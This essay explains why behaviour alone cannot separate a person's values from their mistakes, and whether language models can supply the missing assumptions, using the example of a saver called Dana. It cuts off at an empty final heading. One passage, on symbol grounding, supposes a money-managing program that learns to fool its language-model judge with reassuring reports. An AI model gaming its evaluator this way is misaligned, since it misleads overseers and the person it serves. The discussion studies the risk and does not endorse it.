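# Language models as judges of what people value: does the ambiguity between values and mistakes return?

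## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes

People infer what others value from what they do, and some academic fields try to do the same with statistics. Economists estimate preferences from purchases. Machine-learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods which search a record of someone's behaviour for goals that would explain it. Such methods are useful to AI developers because a system that acts for people needs some account of what they want, which is hard to write by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in both fields, cite cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which a robot's programmers have no obvious numerical goal.

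All of this work has to separate the actions that express a person's values from those that are mistakes, and the actions alone do not show which are which. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of human writing, and some researchers think they have picked up from it the knowledge that people use to tell the two apart. Others answer that human writing contains many conflicting ways of reading behaviour, so somebody still has to choose one. A third view is that no single correct reading is needed.

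Suppose a woman called Dana tells her friends that she is saving for a house, then spends a large sum on a concert ticket. The next day she regrets it and says so. Many people would call the purchase a mistake. Others would say that it showed what she cares about and that her regret is only guilt. Anyone who manages her money, human or software, needs to know which interpretation is right, because they should keep her away from ticket sales if it was a mistake and help her buy a better seat next time if it wasn't.

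### Planners and reward functions

Most later discussion of the problem uses the formulation from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; published at NeurIPS 2018), which involves three objects.

A policy π is a complete rule for behaviour that gives the action Dana takes in every situation she could be in. A reward function R represents what she values by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p is a function that turns reward functions into policies: it takes what a person values and returns what that person does, including all their biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with Dana's policy when p(R) = π, and finding such a pair is called decomposing the policy.

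They also assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so it knows what Dana would do in every situation, including those she never meets. Any remaining doubt therefore does not come from a lack of data. Speech counts as behaviour too, so "I'm saving for a house" and "I wish I hadn't bought it" are part of π, just as the purchase is.

Here are four decompositions of Dana, all of them compatible with everything she does and says.

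| Dana is... | Planner p | Reward function R | What serving R would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational and loves concerts | takes the action with the highest reward | high for the concert, with something extra for sounding prudent to friends | buy her the next ticket |
| impulsive and values saving | takes the action with the highest reward, except when an offer is about to expire, and then takes the offer | high for the house fund and for speaking frankly | keep her away from flash sales |
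| perfectly anti-rational and hates concerts | takes the action with the lowest reward | the concert lover's numbers with every sign reversed | keep her out of concert halls |
| indifferent to everything | returns π whatever the reward function | zero everywhere | nothing in particular, since all outcomes are equal |

Most of Dana's friends would give the impulsive reading. The anti-rational reading sounds implausible, but it is still a valid solution of p(R) = π. In that reading, Dana detests concerts and buys the ticket because she does the worst thing she can by her own values.

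### Any reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The planner that returns π for every reward function satisfies this, which proves the theorem. Dana could value collecting stamps, or being poor, and some planner would still connect that value to her actual behaviour. Theorems of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems. They show that without assumptions about the problem, no method of inference does better than another.

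The planner in the proof looks like a cheat, since it pays no attention to what Dana values. But an observer who rejects it on that ground is relying on a view of how people's values normally lead to their actions, and no record of Dana's actions supplies that view. The authors put the same thing in terms of probability. How likely Dana's policy is under a given reward function depends on which planner she has:

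P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last factor, the probability of each planner before any observation, has to come from something other than the observations. The paper presents this result as an instance of Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

The harm a helper could do in this position can be measured by its regret, which in this literature means the gap between the best total reward obtainable and the total that the chosen policy obtains. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. The helper cannot rule out that reward function, because Dana's behaviour rules out none.

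Researchers had long known that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous, but the older ambiguities are milder. Doubling all of Dana's rewards, for example, is harmless because she still makes the same choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a subtler case, in which the observer already knows how the agent plans, and knows that it plans well up to some random variation. Even then, however rich the data, behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a "shaping" term of the form Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)], where Φ is any function of the current situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and β is the discount on the future. The term moves reward about in time. One version credits Dana's pleasure to the moment when she holds the ticket, and another to the night of the concert. Both versions recommend the same behaviour in the same circumstances, which is not true of the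 four Danas in the table.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists also meet rival explanations that fit the same facts, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule is often enough to get around no-free-lunch theorems. The paper makes the surprising argument that it does not rule out the anti-rational or the indifferent Dana, though both may seem contrived.

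Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Suppose an observer looks for the simplest pair (p, R) compatible with Dana's policy π. Any program that outputs such a pair can be made to output π by adding a short instruction to apply p to R. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π.

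Going from π back to a planner and reward function is just as simple. The observer can set every reward to zero and use a planner that always returns π, which gives the indifferent Dana. Or the observer can define a reward function R_π that equals 1 whenever an action is the one π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and pair it with a greedy planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This Dana wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment. Reversing the signs of both the greedy planner and R_π gives a third pair. These pairs are called degenerate, and each takes only a few instructions beyond those for π, so its complexity is within a small constant of the minimum.

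Sign reversal works on sensible decompositions as well. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

and the reversed pair is compatible whenever the original is. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program. Hence an impulsive Dana who values saving, and a Dana who hates saving and has the reversed planner, are about equally simple. On the podcast AXRP (2020) the host, Daniel Filan, asked the researcher Rohin Shah whether someone who acts perfectly on one set of preferences isn't indistinguishable from someone who does exactly the worst thing by the opposite set. Shah agreed that this is so unless one adds assumptions.

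Program length depends on the programming language, and the paper acknowledges that one could invent a language in which the sensible decomposition has a one-character name. Its results hold for languages that can express a handful of basic operations, such as negation and picking a maximum, in short programs, which seems a fair restriction. The paper argues that the sensible decomposition is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, but does not prove it and labels it a conjecture. The main reason given is that a sensible account of Dana has to contain the size of each of her biases, for instance how far an irrelevant number would shift the price she will pay for chocolate and how far for wine, while the degenerate pairs contain no such information.

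That step is open to challenge, because a very intricate decomposition can still be the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour if the person's mind works that way. The paper does not rule this out. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, although "about equally simple" may not be close enough to count as a tie. Under the usual convention, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, so a difference of ten bits is a factor of about a thousand, and a strict application of Occam's razor would not treat the two as equal. But which one is shorter, and by how much, depends on the language chosen for writing the programs, and that choice is a weak basis for deciding whether Dana wants a house.

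Modified versions of Occam's razor have not done much better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length barely changes how the degenerate pairs rank. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be of similar complexity. This excludes the three standard degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them. For example, a model in which Dana is indifferent on weekdays and greedy for R_π at weekends meets the requirement but is no more sensible than they are.

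### Normative assumptions

To separate values from mistakes, an observer needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about values or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. In the blog post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong tried out the assumption that people report their values accurately when they express regret, in the ordinary sense of the word.

His example is a person who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and who says "I'm happy with my gift" after the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after the iPhone. Under the assumption, these statements mean that the person values the sword more; otherwise they are just noises the person makes in certain situations. But the assumption does not determine the planner, because the person may be rational and sincere, or may be anti-rational and want to lie about wanting the sword, but botch the lie so badly that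 they tell the truth.

Under this assumption, Dana's regret the next day shows that she ranks the house fund above the ticket, so she did not buy it because she valued the concert more. She may still be impulsive, or she may be anti-rational, buying the ticket because she wants the house and announcing her disappointment because she wants to hide it. Armstrong proposes watching more behaviour. If a person's actions over many trials agree with their stated values, a rational planner is the simplest explanation, because the alternatives would have to be anti-rational in several separate ways. Occam's razor can therefore help once an assumption is in place.

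Stated regret is not always accurate, as Armstrong admits. People say things to a relative who has just given them a present that they would not say in private, and Dana may say she regrets a choice because she is talking to a thrifty father. A reader of the post raised the case of someone who regrets every choice, whose regret would carry no information. A rule for when to trust regret would have to cover all these contexts, and a long and complicated rule brings back the original difficulty of telling biases from values. Asking Dana whether her regret was genuine does not settle the matter either, unless one also assumes that her answers to such questions are reliable.

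Armstrong holds that these assumptions are neither correct nor incorrect, since no observation bears on them, and that they are part of the definition of a person's reward function. A reader objected that this presupposes moral anti-realism (the view that no facts about value are independent of anyone's attitudes), and that a realist could see the same assumptions as attempts to describe something that already exists. The formal result does not settle which view is right, but on either one the assumptions have to come from outside the record of behaviour.

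People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Almost everyone, for example, regards it as a bias to let an irrelevant number affect a price. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann also collect evidence that the agreement is partial, because judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person.

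### What more data can and cannot settle

Data can establish what Dana does. Rawat and Rust note that with enough pairs of situations and actions, a program can learn a person's decision rule without assuming that the actions are optimal; the rationality assumption is needed to infer the preferences behind the rule. Data can also rule out decompositions that predict different behaviour. If Dana buys tickets only when a countdown clock is running, she is not simply a concert lover who would buy at any hour, but she could still be a concert lover who also enjoys beating the clock.

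When two decompositions predict the same behaviour in every situation, observation has no grip on them. Each makes any given record of behaviour equally likely, so the ratio of their probabilities after the data equals the ratio before:

P(p, R | data) / P(p′, R′ | data) = P(p, R) / P(p′, R′)

Physics also has theories that observation cannot tell apart. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong describes one in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour either theory, but the choice doesn't matter for prediction because both predict the same things. The choice between explanations of a person's preferences does matter, because someone may act on it. A commenter under the post gave two examples. An AI might infer that a person doesn't really want coffee and drinks it because of some limitation, and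 help them cut down. By the same kind of reasoning, it might infer that people want heroin, since those who try it behave as if they did, and that not trying it is a mistake.

Another approach is to learn the link between values and behaviour from cases where the values are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and takes this approach. It trains a system on records of behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it, to infer rewards directly from new behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, the system recovered the goals from poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method needs the labels, and it needs the new behaviour to come from the same kind of source as the training examples. In the robot tasks, the experimenters knew the goals because they had set them.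 For Dana, somebody would have to provide examples of people labelled with their true values, and whoever chose the labels would already have made the normative assumptions.

Guessing the planner instead is risky. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and Abate that an incorrect model of how people act almost always leads to incorrect reward functions.

### Folk psychology and language models

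When Dana's friends call her purchase a slip, they are using folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs, desires and mistakes. Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of such explanations, and a language model that learns from these texts may acquire its own folk psychology. Researchers who hope that language models can tell values from mistakes are relying on that learned folk psychology.

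Developers build these models in stages. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a story about Dana, it produces a likely continuation. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a settled character. One common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on people's preferences between outputs. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it arose for problems where designing a reward function directly is hard. A persona is a character, with its own beliefs and outlook, that a model can simulate. The same base model can continue Dana's story in the voice of a financial adviser or a touring musician.

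Whether a model has a good theory of other people is a separate question from whether it has a mind. A chess program can mark a move as a blunder without anyone deciding whether the program wants to win, because the rules of chess fix what counts as winning. Similarly, a language model that calls Dana's ticket an impulse buy is applying a theory of Dana, and researchers can compare its verdicts with people's without knowing whether the model has desires or regrets of its own. Unlike the chess program, however, the language model has no rulebook that fixes the goal.

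## The view that language models supply the missing assumptions

Armstrong, who had helped prove that this gap exists, made the best-known case for using language models to fill it. In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, a blog post online by February 2023, he accepted the impossibility result and proposed a practical way around it. He argued that people's writing is full of normative assumptions, stated and unstated, so a model trained on it has absorbed them, and users can draw them out.

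He had already looked for the assumptions in people's heads. In an earlier post, *Is my result wrong?*, he took up an obvious objection to the theorem, which is that people constantly work out what others want, and the others often agree that they got it right. Armstrong's explanation was that humans share roughly the same machinery for this task, which he called empathy modules. Write E_H(h_K) for person H's estimate of K's preferences from K's outward history, and E_K(ȟ_K) for K's own estimate from the inside. In ordinary situations,

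E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

so two observers, H and J, reach about the same view of K, and K broadly agrees with both. The modules would hold the assumptions that people share.

Getting E into a machine was difficult. Programmers could put in their own judgements one task at a time. Armstrong's example is a clickbait detector, whose programmers collect headlines they think people will click on but not want to read, so the software contains their judgements about which clicks are mistakes. In a discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he argued for extracting the general method people use to infer each other's values, because an observer could use it to learn anyone's values. An observer who had learned only one person's values would know nothing about the next person's.

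### Kasparov's queen

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, doubted that the theorem mattered much in practice. He pointed to a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won in 1997 against the computer Deep Blue. In the anti-rational reading, Kasparov was trying to lose, played badly and won by accident. Russell thought this assumption was ridiculous.

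Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but pointed to his own chess games against his young daughter. He wanted her to enjoy them, so he played below his best and sometimes tried to lose without making it obvious. Some of these attempts failed because she missed the trick he had left for her. The explanation that is absurd for Kasparov's game was true of some of Armstrong's. The two cases differ in context, and Armstrong argued that an AI does not automatically know what the context means. Kasparov played in public for $700,000, but real dollars and Monopoly dollars are both coloured paper or cloth, and nothing in the material shows that people care about only one of them.

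Armstrong then tried both settings on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old. In one prompt, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for the prize and moved his queen to d3, when d4 would have been better. Armstrong asked for a best guess about whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, given his passion for chess, the money and the prestige. In the other prompt, Kasparov made the same inferior move while playing his young daughter and trying to encourage her. GPT-3 answered that his intentions were hard to know, but that he probably cared more about her enjoying chess than about winning.

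In another test, Armstrong described himself growing red in the face and shouting insults at some people, and asked GPT-3 whether he wished to help them. GPT-3 replied that it didn't sound like he did. When he asked whether any context would change this, it replied that the people might have done something wrong and he might have wanted to make them aware of it.

This evidence is thin. Armstrong reported only a handful of unscored prompts, and the one about the daughter reveals much of the father's motive. A commenter who tried the prompts on the original GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, got a wide range of unhelpful answers. But Armstrong claimed only that the model had some judgement and that its successors would have more. The chess prompts are still useful because both contained the same error and the model's verdict changed with the context, as a person's would.

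### Why predicting text would teach the assumptions

The text that a language model learns from includes explanations of people's motives and errors. The model has to predict these too, and would do so badly without a grasp of folk psychology. The system that Schwarzer and colleagues built needed records of behaviour, each labelled with the goal behind it. Human writing contains a huge number of such pairs of behaviour and goal, although the goals are the ones that some writer attributed.

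Values also shape writing that mentions no motives. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the probability that a language model gives to the next word depends implicitly on the values that guided the people who wrote its training text, so its answers do not separate knowledge from values. This would explain how GPT-3 could interpret Kasparov's move sensibly without an explicit rule about prize money. The drawback is that when assumptions are mixed with facts, nobody can easily tell which of them produced a given answer.

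The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem sees only a person's policy and environment. A language model's training text also contains what other people say about people like Dana, which is not part of her policy, so that observer is not a good description of the model.

A sceptic can restore the premise by counting the commentary as more behaviour. On this view, when Dana's friends call her impulsive, that is just something they do, and an observer has to assume that such remarks tend to be true before learning anything about Dana from them. Armstrong accepted this. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* he wrote that a superintelligent AI could have all of Wikipedia, all of social science and perfect predictions of human behaviour, and still conclude that humans are fully rational, without being wrong. Such an AI would know what people say about one another's mistakes but would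 have no reason to adopt their view.

Somebody therefore still has to make a normative assumption, but language models make it much shorter to state. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong argued that a simple assumption can single out a highly complex reward function. "Interpret Dana's behaviour as people would" is a simple assumption in this sense. Applying it takes a great deal of knowledge about regret, salaries, concerts and thrifty fathers, which a language model has already learned. Armstrong and Mindermann expected any sensible decomposition to be long because of this sort of detail.

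A commenter on the post about language models suggested evolution as another source of information beyond behaviour. Natural selection shaped humans in a particular environment, so their rewards should correlate with reproductive success and their imperfect decision-making should be efficient in that environment. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as reproductive success, when the two differ. Text is better in this respect because it records goals that people would recognise as their own.

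### Extraction, step by step

Armstrong sketched the method only loosely, in his examples and in replies to comments, but the sketch can be filled in with Dana's case.

1. **Describe the behaviour and its context.** The description should include the ticket and its price, the savings, the countdown clock on the sales page, and what Dana said before and after. What the describer leaves out can matter a lot. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. If the observer knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes much more likely.
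2. **Ask for goals and errors together.** Once an observer has settled what Dana values, her behaviour shows where she went wrong, and the reverse is also true. A useful answer would set out several such combinations and say how plausible each one is.
3. **Ask what evidence would change the answer.** Armstrong wanted to ask the model how its prediction could be checked and what more information it needed. For Dana, it would help to know whether she would accept a refund, since an impulsive saver probably would and a concert lover probably wouldn't.
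4. **Pass the result to a system that acts.** This could be a program that manages Dana's money. A commenter saw a difficulty with the format: a language model works with goals in words, while a system that optimises needs a function that returns numbers. "She wants the house more than concerts, except for one band" is easy to understand and hard to maximise.

*Masked IRL* (2025) describes a way for robots to learn reward functions from people's demonstrations of a task and the instructions that come with them. A language model uses common sense to mark which features of the situation matter, and training penalises any reward function that responds to the others. The language model also uses the demonstration to interpret vague instructions. This reduces ambiguity about which features of a scene someone cares about, but the paper does not test whether a model can recognise when a demonstrator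 is failing to do what they want.

### Inverting the model

A commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that asking the model directly about a person's goals would work well. The commenter argued that statements of the form "she did this, so her goal must be that" are rare in training text and often inaccurate, because goals are harder to describe than behaviour. The commenter therefore proposed giving the model candidate values and seeing which of them best predict what the person did. Armstrong replied that the model already maps behaviour to goals, and that he had a series of questions in mind. The commenter may be wrong that such statements are rare if stories count, since stories often state motives, but the worry about accuracy applies to stories too.

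Researchers had previously inverted hand-written models of human choice. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated people crossing a small map to find lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut shop. These simulated people could have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop was open. They could also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d days away counted for only 1/(1 + d) of its value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them now. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they choose to wait for the $110, since 110/32 is more than 100/31, but when day 30 arrives they take the $100 instead.

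One of the simulated people, Alice, prefers the café and sets out for it, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar preferences, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The program has to work backwards from the routes. It considers every combination θ of preferences, beliefs, type of discounting, strength of discounting and random noise within set limits, gives them equal weight at the start, and applies Bayes' rule:

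P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ)

In one test, the agent chose the doughnut shop on two trips and the café on one. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, while a version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is close to the program's figure, but the margin includes an even split.

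Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain single trips like Alice's and Beth's. A group of 120 had seen the agent choose the café before and knew that its beliefs were accurate. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Two smaller groups, of 31 and 40, wrote their own explanations without this background, and more often mentioned a false belief or a simple preference for the shop where the agent ended up. For both trips, the three most likely explanations were the same for the program and the people.

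Evans and colleagues tested the program against folk psychology, using people's judgements as the standard. They named finding another standard as a priority for later work. They also made a normative assumption when they chose in advance which kinds of agent the program could consider, none of which was anti-rational.

A language model can take the place of the hand-written agents. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) has a small example in which a person says "I'd like something sweet" and a robot has to decide whether they want cocoa or noodles. The system prompts a language model to role-play someone who wants cocoa, and then someone who wants noodles, and records how likely the sentence is each time. It then divides each score by the total:

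score(cocoa) = π(u, cocoa) / [π(u, cocoa) + π(u, noodles)]

where u is the sentence and π is the probability from the model. If these probabilities were, say, 0.02 and 0.001, cocoa would score about 95%.

*MMToM-QA* (2024) applies the same idea to actions and beliefs. A language model receives a goal, a situation and a list of places where the person thinks an object might be, and scores how likely the person's next action is. The system removes places from the list one at a time. If the action is least likely when the cupboard is missing, the person probably believes that the object is in the cupboard. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model also proposes the hypotheses, and the system discards the unlikely ones before applying Bayes' rule. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) compares versions that apply Bayes' rule mathematically with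 versions that leave this step to the language model.

Inversion also avoids the need for the missing planner probabilities in Armstrong and Mindermann's formula. A language model that role-plays someone with the values R directly estimates P(π | R), averaged over the ways people in its training text pursue what they want, including impulsively and forgetfully. If the prompt describes a woman who hates concerts, the model assigns a very low probability to her buying an expensive concert ticket.

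But the prompt could also describe a woman who hates concerts and always does the opposite of what she wants. The purchase is then as likely as it is under any sensible reading. More diverse behaviour, which the commenter hoped would remove such ambiguities, cannot remove this one. To rule out this description, an observer needs to know how rare such people are, which the likelihoods do not include. The observer could ask the model how plausible each kind of person is to begin with, but that is close to Armstrong's direct question.

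### Symbol grounding and new situations

One of Armstrong's two caveats to his conclusion was symbol grounding, the problem of connecting words to the things they stand for. A language model works on descriptions, and an excellent textual understanding of "ensure human flourishing" is of little use if the AI means something else by "human" and "flourishing".

One commenter thought this would hardly be a problem for capable models, since language reflects the world. "Dogs are mammals" is more common in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Someone replied that if a system's goal consists of words, the system has an incentive to move those words away from their correct meanings, because flourishing is much easier to ensure if the word's meaning can change. The commenter answered that this happens only if the system pursuing the goal also controls the interpretation, and that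 a pure text predictor has no incentive to distort meanings. The response was that a separate system could still manipulate or fool the interpreter.

This last form of the caveat seems the most serious, because it would apply even if the interpreter understood everything correctly. Suppose the program managing Dana's money scores well whenever a language model judges from the program's reports that she is content. The program may learn to write reassuring reports.

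The other caveat was about new situations. Nobody has defined "human" or "flourishing" for every possible future, so an AI would have to extend these concepts as people would. The same commenter expected it to do so if they are natural abstractions, meaning concepts that capable learners tend to arrive at independently. De Font-Reaulx offers a more concrete reason for optimism, which is that people's values support one another and so allow predictions about things they have never encountered. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens other things that nearly everyone values. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

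V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value of o in itself and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. Suppose that a vaccination has no value in itself, that it cuts someone's risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and that flu has a value of −10. The vaccination is then worth 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 to them. It is worth nothing to someone who is immune anyway.

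This partly answers Armstrong's concern. An AI could predict that people would want to avoid a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because it would damage things they already care about. The formula is less helpful when the doubt is about r itself, such as whether a digital copy of Dana is a human whose flourishing matters, because that question isn't about effects on other outcomes. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open the case of someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe that it barely affects their health. An AI that knew how this person's values fit together could tell that they value smoking because of a false belief, but not whether it should help them smoke.

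### Which decompositions become improbable

Dana's behaviour cannot shift the odds between the impulsive reading and the anti-rational one. Occam's razor gives the two readings similar starting probabilities, but a language model strongly favours the impulsive one. Suppose that, after reading Dana's whole story, it puts 60% on the impulsive saver, 39% on the concert lover and one in a million on the woman who hates concerts and always acts against her own wishes. The odds for the impulsive Dana over the anti-rational one are then 600,000 to 1. The figures are invented, but people who always act against their own wishes are so rare in human writing that the order of magnitude is not far-fetched. The Dana who is indifferent to everything would also get a tiny share, because writers describe apathetic people but rarely show them saving for a house and regretting a ticket.

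A helper that starts from human text therefore has good reason to reject the degenerate decompositions, and to that extent Armstrong is right that language models avoid the impossibility result. But in the same example, the odds favor the impulsive saver over the concert lover by only about 3 to 2, and human writing contains plenty of support for both.

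## The view that choosing an interpreter brings the ambiguity back

Armstrong's proposal assumes that we should interpret Dana's behaviour as people would, but people would interpret it in several ways. A touring musician might think she spent the money well, while a financial adviser might think a countdown clock rushed her into a mistake. Each of them is an interpreter, meaning a consistent way of judging whether behaviour reflects a person's values or a mistake. A profession, a culture or a single author can also be an interpreter. A language model has learned from all of these, and the objection to Armstrong's proposal is that somebody still has to choose among them.

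The argument has five premises:

1. A model trained to predict text learns to predict what many different authors would say about a person's values and mistakes.
2. Those authors disagree about the same behaviour.
3. The context in which the model receives a question sets the weight that each author's reading gets.
4. No context is neutral, because every prompt, including a bare question, produces some set of weights.
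5. Nothing in the text shows which weights are right.

Anyone who accepts the model's verdict therefore makes a normative assumption, because they rely on weights that the text did not supply. Armstrong accepted that a normative assumption would remain, so the dispute is about how much a short one can still settle.

*Taking a SEAT* (2025) starts from the observation that readers of the same text disagree about which human values it expresses, perhaps because their own values differ. It therefore investigates whether a language model can use a particular reader's earlier annotations to predict how that reader will interpret a text, rather than looking for one correct label.

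### The weights decide the verdict

Let b be a description of someone's behaviour, c the context in which the model receives it, and D a decomposition, such as "Dana values saving and slipped". The argument then becomes a formula:

P(D | b, c) = Σᵢ P(i | b, c) P(D | b, i)

The sum runs over interpreters i. P(D | b, i) is the probability that interpreter i assigns to the decomposition, and P(i | b, c) is that interpreter's weight. All the facts about Dana belong in b. The context c contains everything else, such as the question's wording, the role the user assigns to the model and the earlier conversation.

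*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same equation for dialogue. The probability of a speaker's next utterance is an average over the hidden states the speaker might be in, such as beliefs, emotions and goals, each weighted by its probability given the conversation so far. "She slipped" is also something a speaker might say, so extending the equation from utterances to decompositions is a small step.

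Suppose there are three interpreters, and that two contexts weight them differently. The figures are invented.

| Interpreter | Chance that Dana slipped | Weight in one context | Weight in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touring musician | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Financial adviser | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Counsellor | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The weighted averages are

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.32

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60

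Dana did the same things in both contexts, and no interpreter's judgement of her changed. But a program that acts on the likelier reading would look for a better seat in one context and keep her away from ticket sales in the other. With these three interpreters, "slip" is the likelier reading whenever the adviser's weight is more than four thirds of the musician's. The counsellor's weight makes no difference, because the counsellor gives each reading a probability of 0.5.

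Very little is needed to move the weights this far. By Bayes' rule, the weight of an interpreter depends on how likely that interpreter was to produce the text so far:

P(i | b, c) ∝ P(b, c | i) P(i)

Suppose the three start with equal weights, and the user writes that Dana "blew" her money. If the adviser is three times as likely as either of the others to use that word here, the adviser's weight rises to 0.6 and the other two fall to 0.2 each. If the user instead writes that she "finally treated herself", and the musician is three times as likely as the others to put it that way, the musician's weight rises to 0.6. In both cases the model updates the weights by how likely each person is to write such a sentence, not by how well each understands Dana.

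Giving every interpreter the same weight is less neutral than it may look, because the verdict can depend on how finely one divides up the financial professions. In this example, equal weights give 0.47, just too low to count as a slip. If someone counts mortgage advisers and debt advisers as two interpreters, each with a probability of 0.8, equal weights give 0.55, which is high enough, even though Dana's behaviour hasn't changed.

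### How one model comes to hold many interpreters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated the mechanism with an imaginary encyclopedia. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single author and no label giving the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them.

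The model wrote as each type of author instead of blending their beliefs into a compromise. Of the articles it produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time. Andreas concluded that when a model is trained on authors with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any statement. Beliefs exist, he argued, only for the individual authors it models in a given context. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask what the model as a whole thinks about Dana.

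Real text can produce a similar effect. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, in which reviewers often disagree about whether a product is good. One unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and the researchers could make the model write praise or complaints by fixing its value. Such a model gives no settled answer about whether a product is good until something sets that unit.

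Language models don't fit the formula exactly, because they can mix interpreters within a single answer. One GPT-3 continuation that Andreas quotes has a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but whose mother always made it for them in childhood. No coherent author would write this. An answer about Dana could likewise start with the adviser's premises and end with the musician's conclusion. Such mixing brings a model no closer to having one interpreter of its own, but it means that the weights are a simplification and that nobody can simply read them off.

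Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, build on the online writer janus's description of language models as simulators that can produce any number of characters. They compare a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions. Unlike a person, who thinks of an object and keeps to it, a chatbot with no way to make a note doesn't settle on an object, but generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier answers just as well.

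The same could happen with a verdict on Dana. If the model puts the chance of a slip at 0.60 and samples its answer accordingly, about four in ten regenerated replies will call the purchase a sound choice. Each reply may give good reasons and be consistent with the earlier conversation. Shanahan and colleagues add that a base model has no authentic voice behind its characters. If they are right, no prompt will reveal the model's own view of Dana's purchase.

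A user could ask for a particular interpreter, but a short description does not identify one. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits fit many people, so a model given the same traits twice can fill in the rest inconsistently. "Answer as a financial adviser" covers both advisers who tell clients to enjoy their money and advisers who tell them to cancel their streaming subscriptions. Kang and colleagues suggest that giving the model a long life story as context comes closer to specifying one speaker, but someone would then have to decide whose life story to use.

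### What post-training settles

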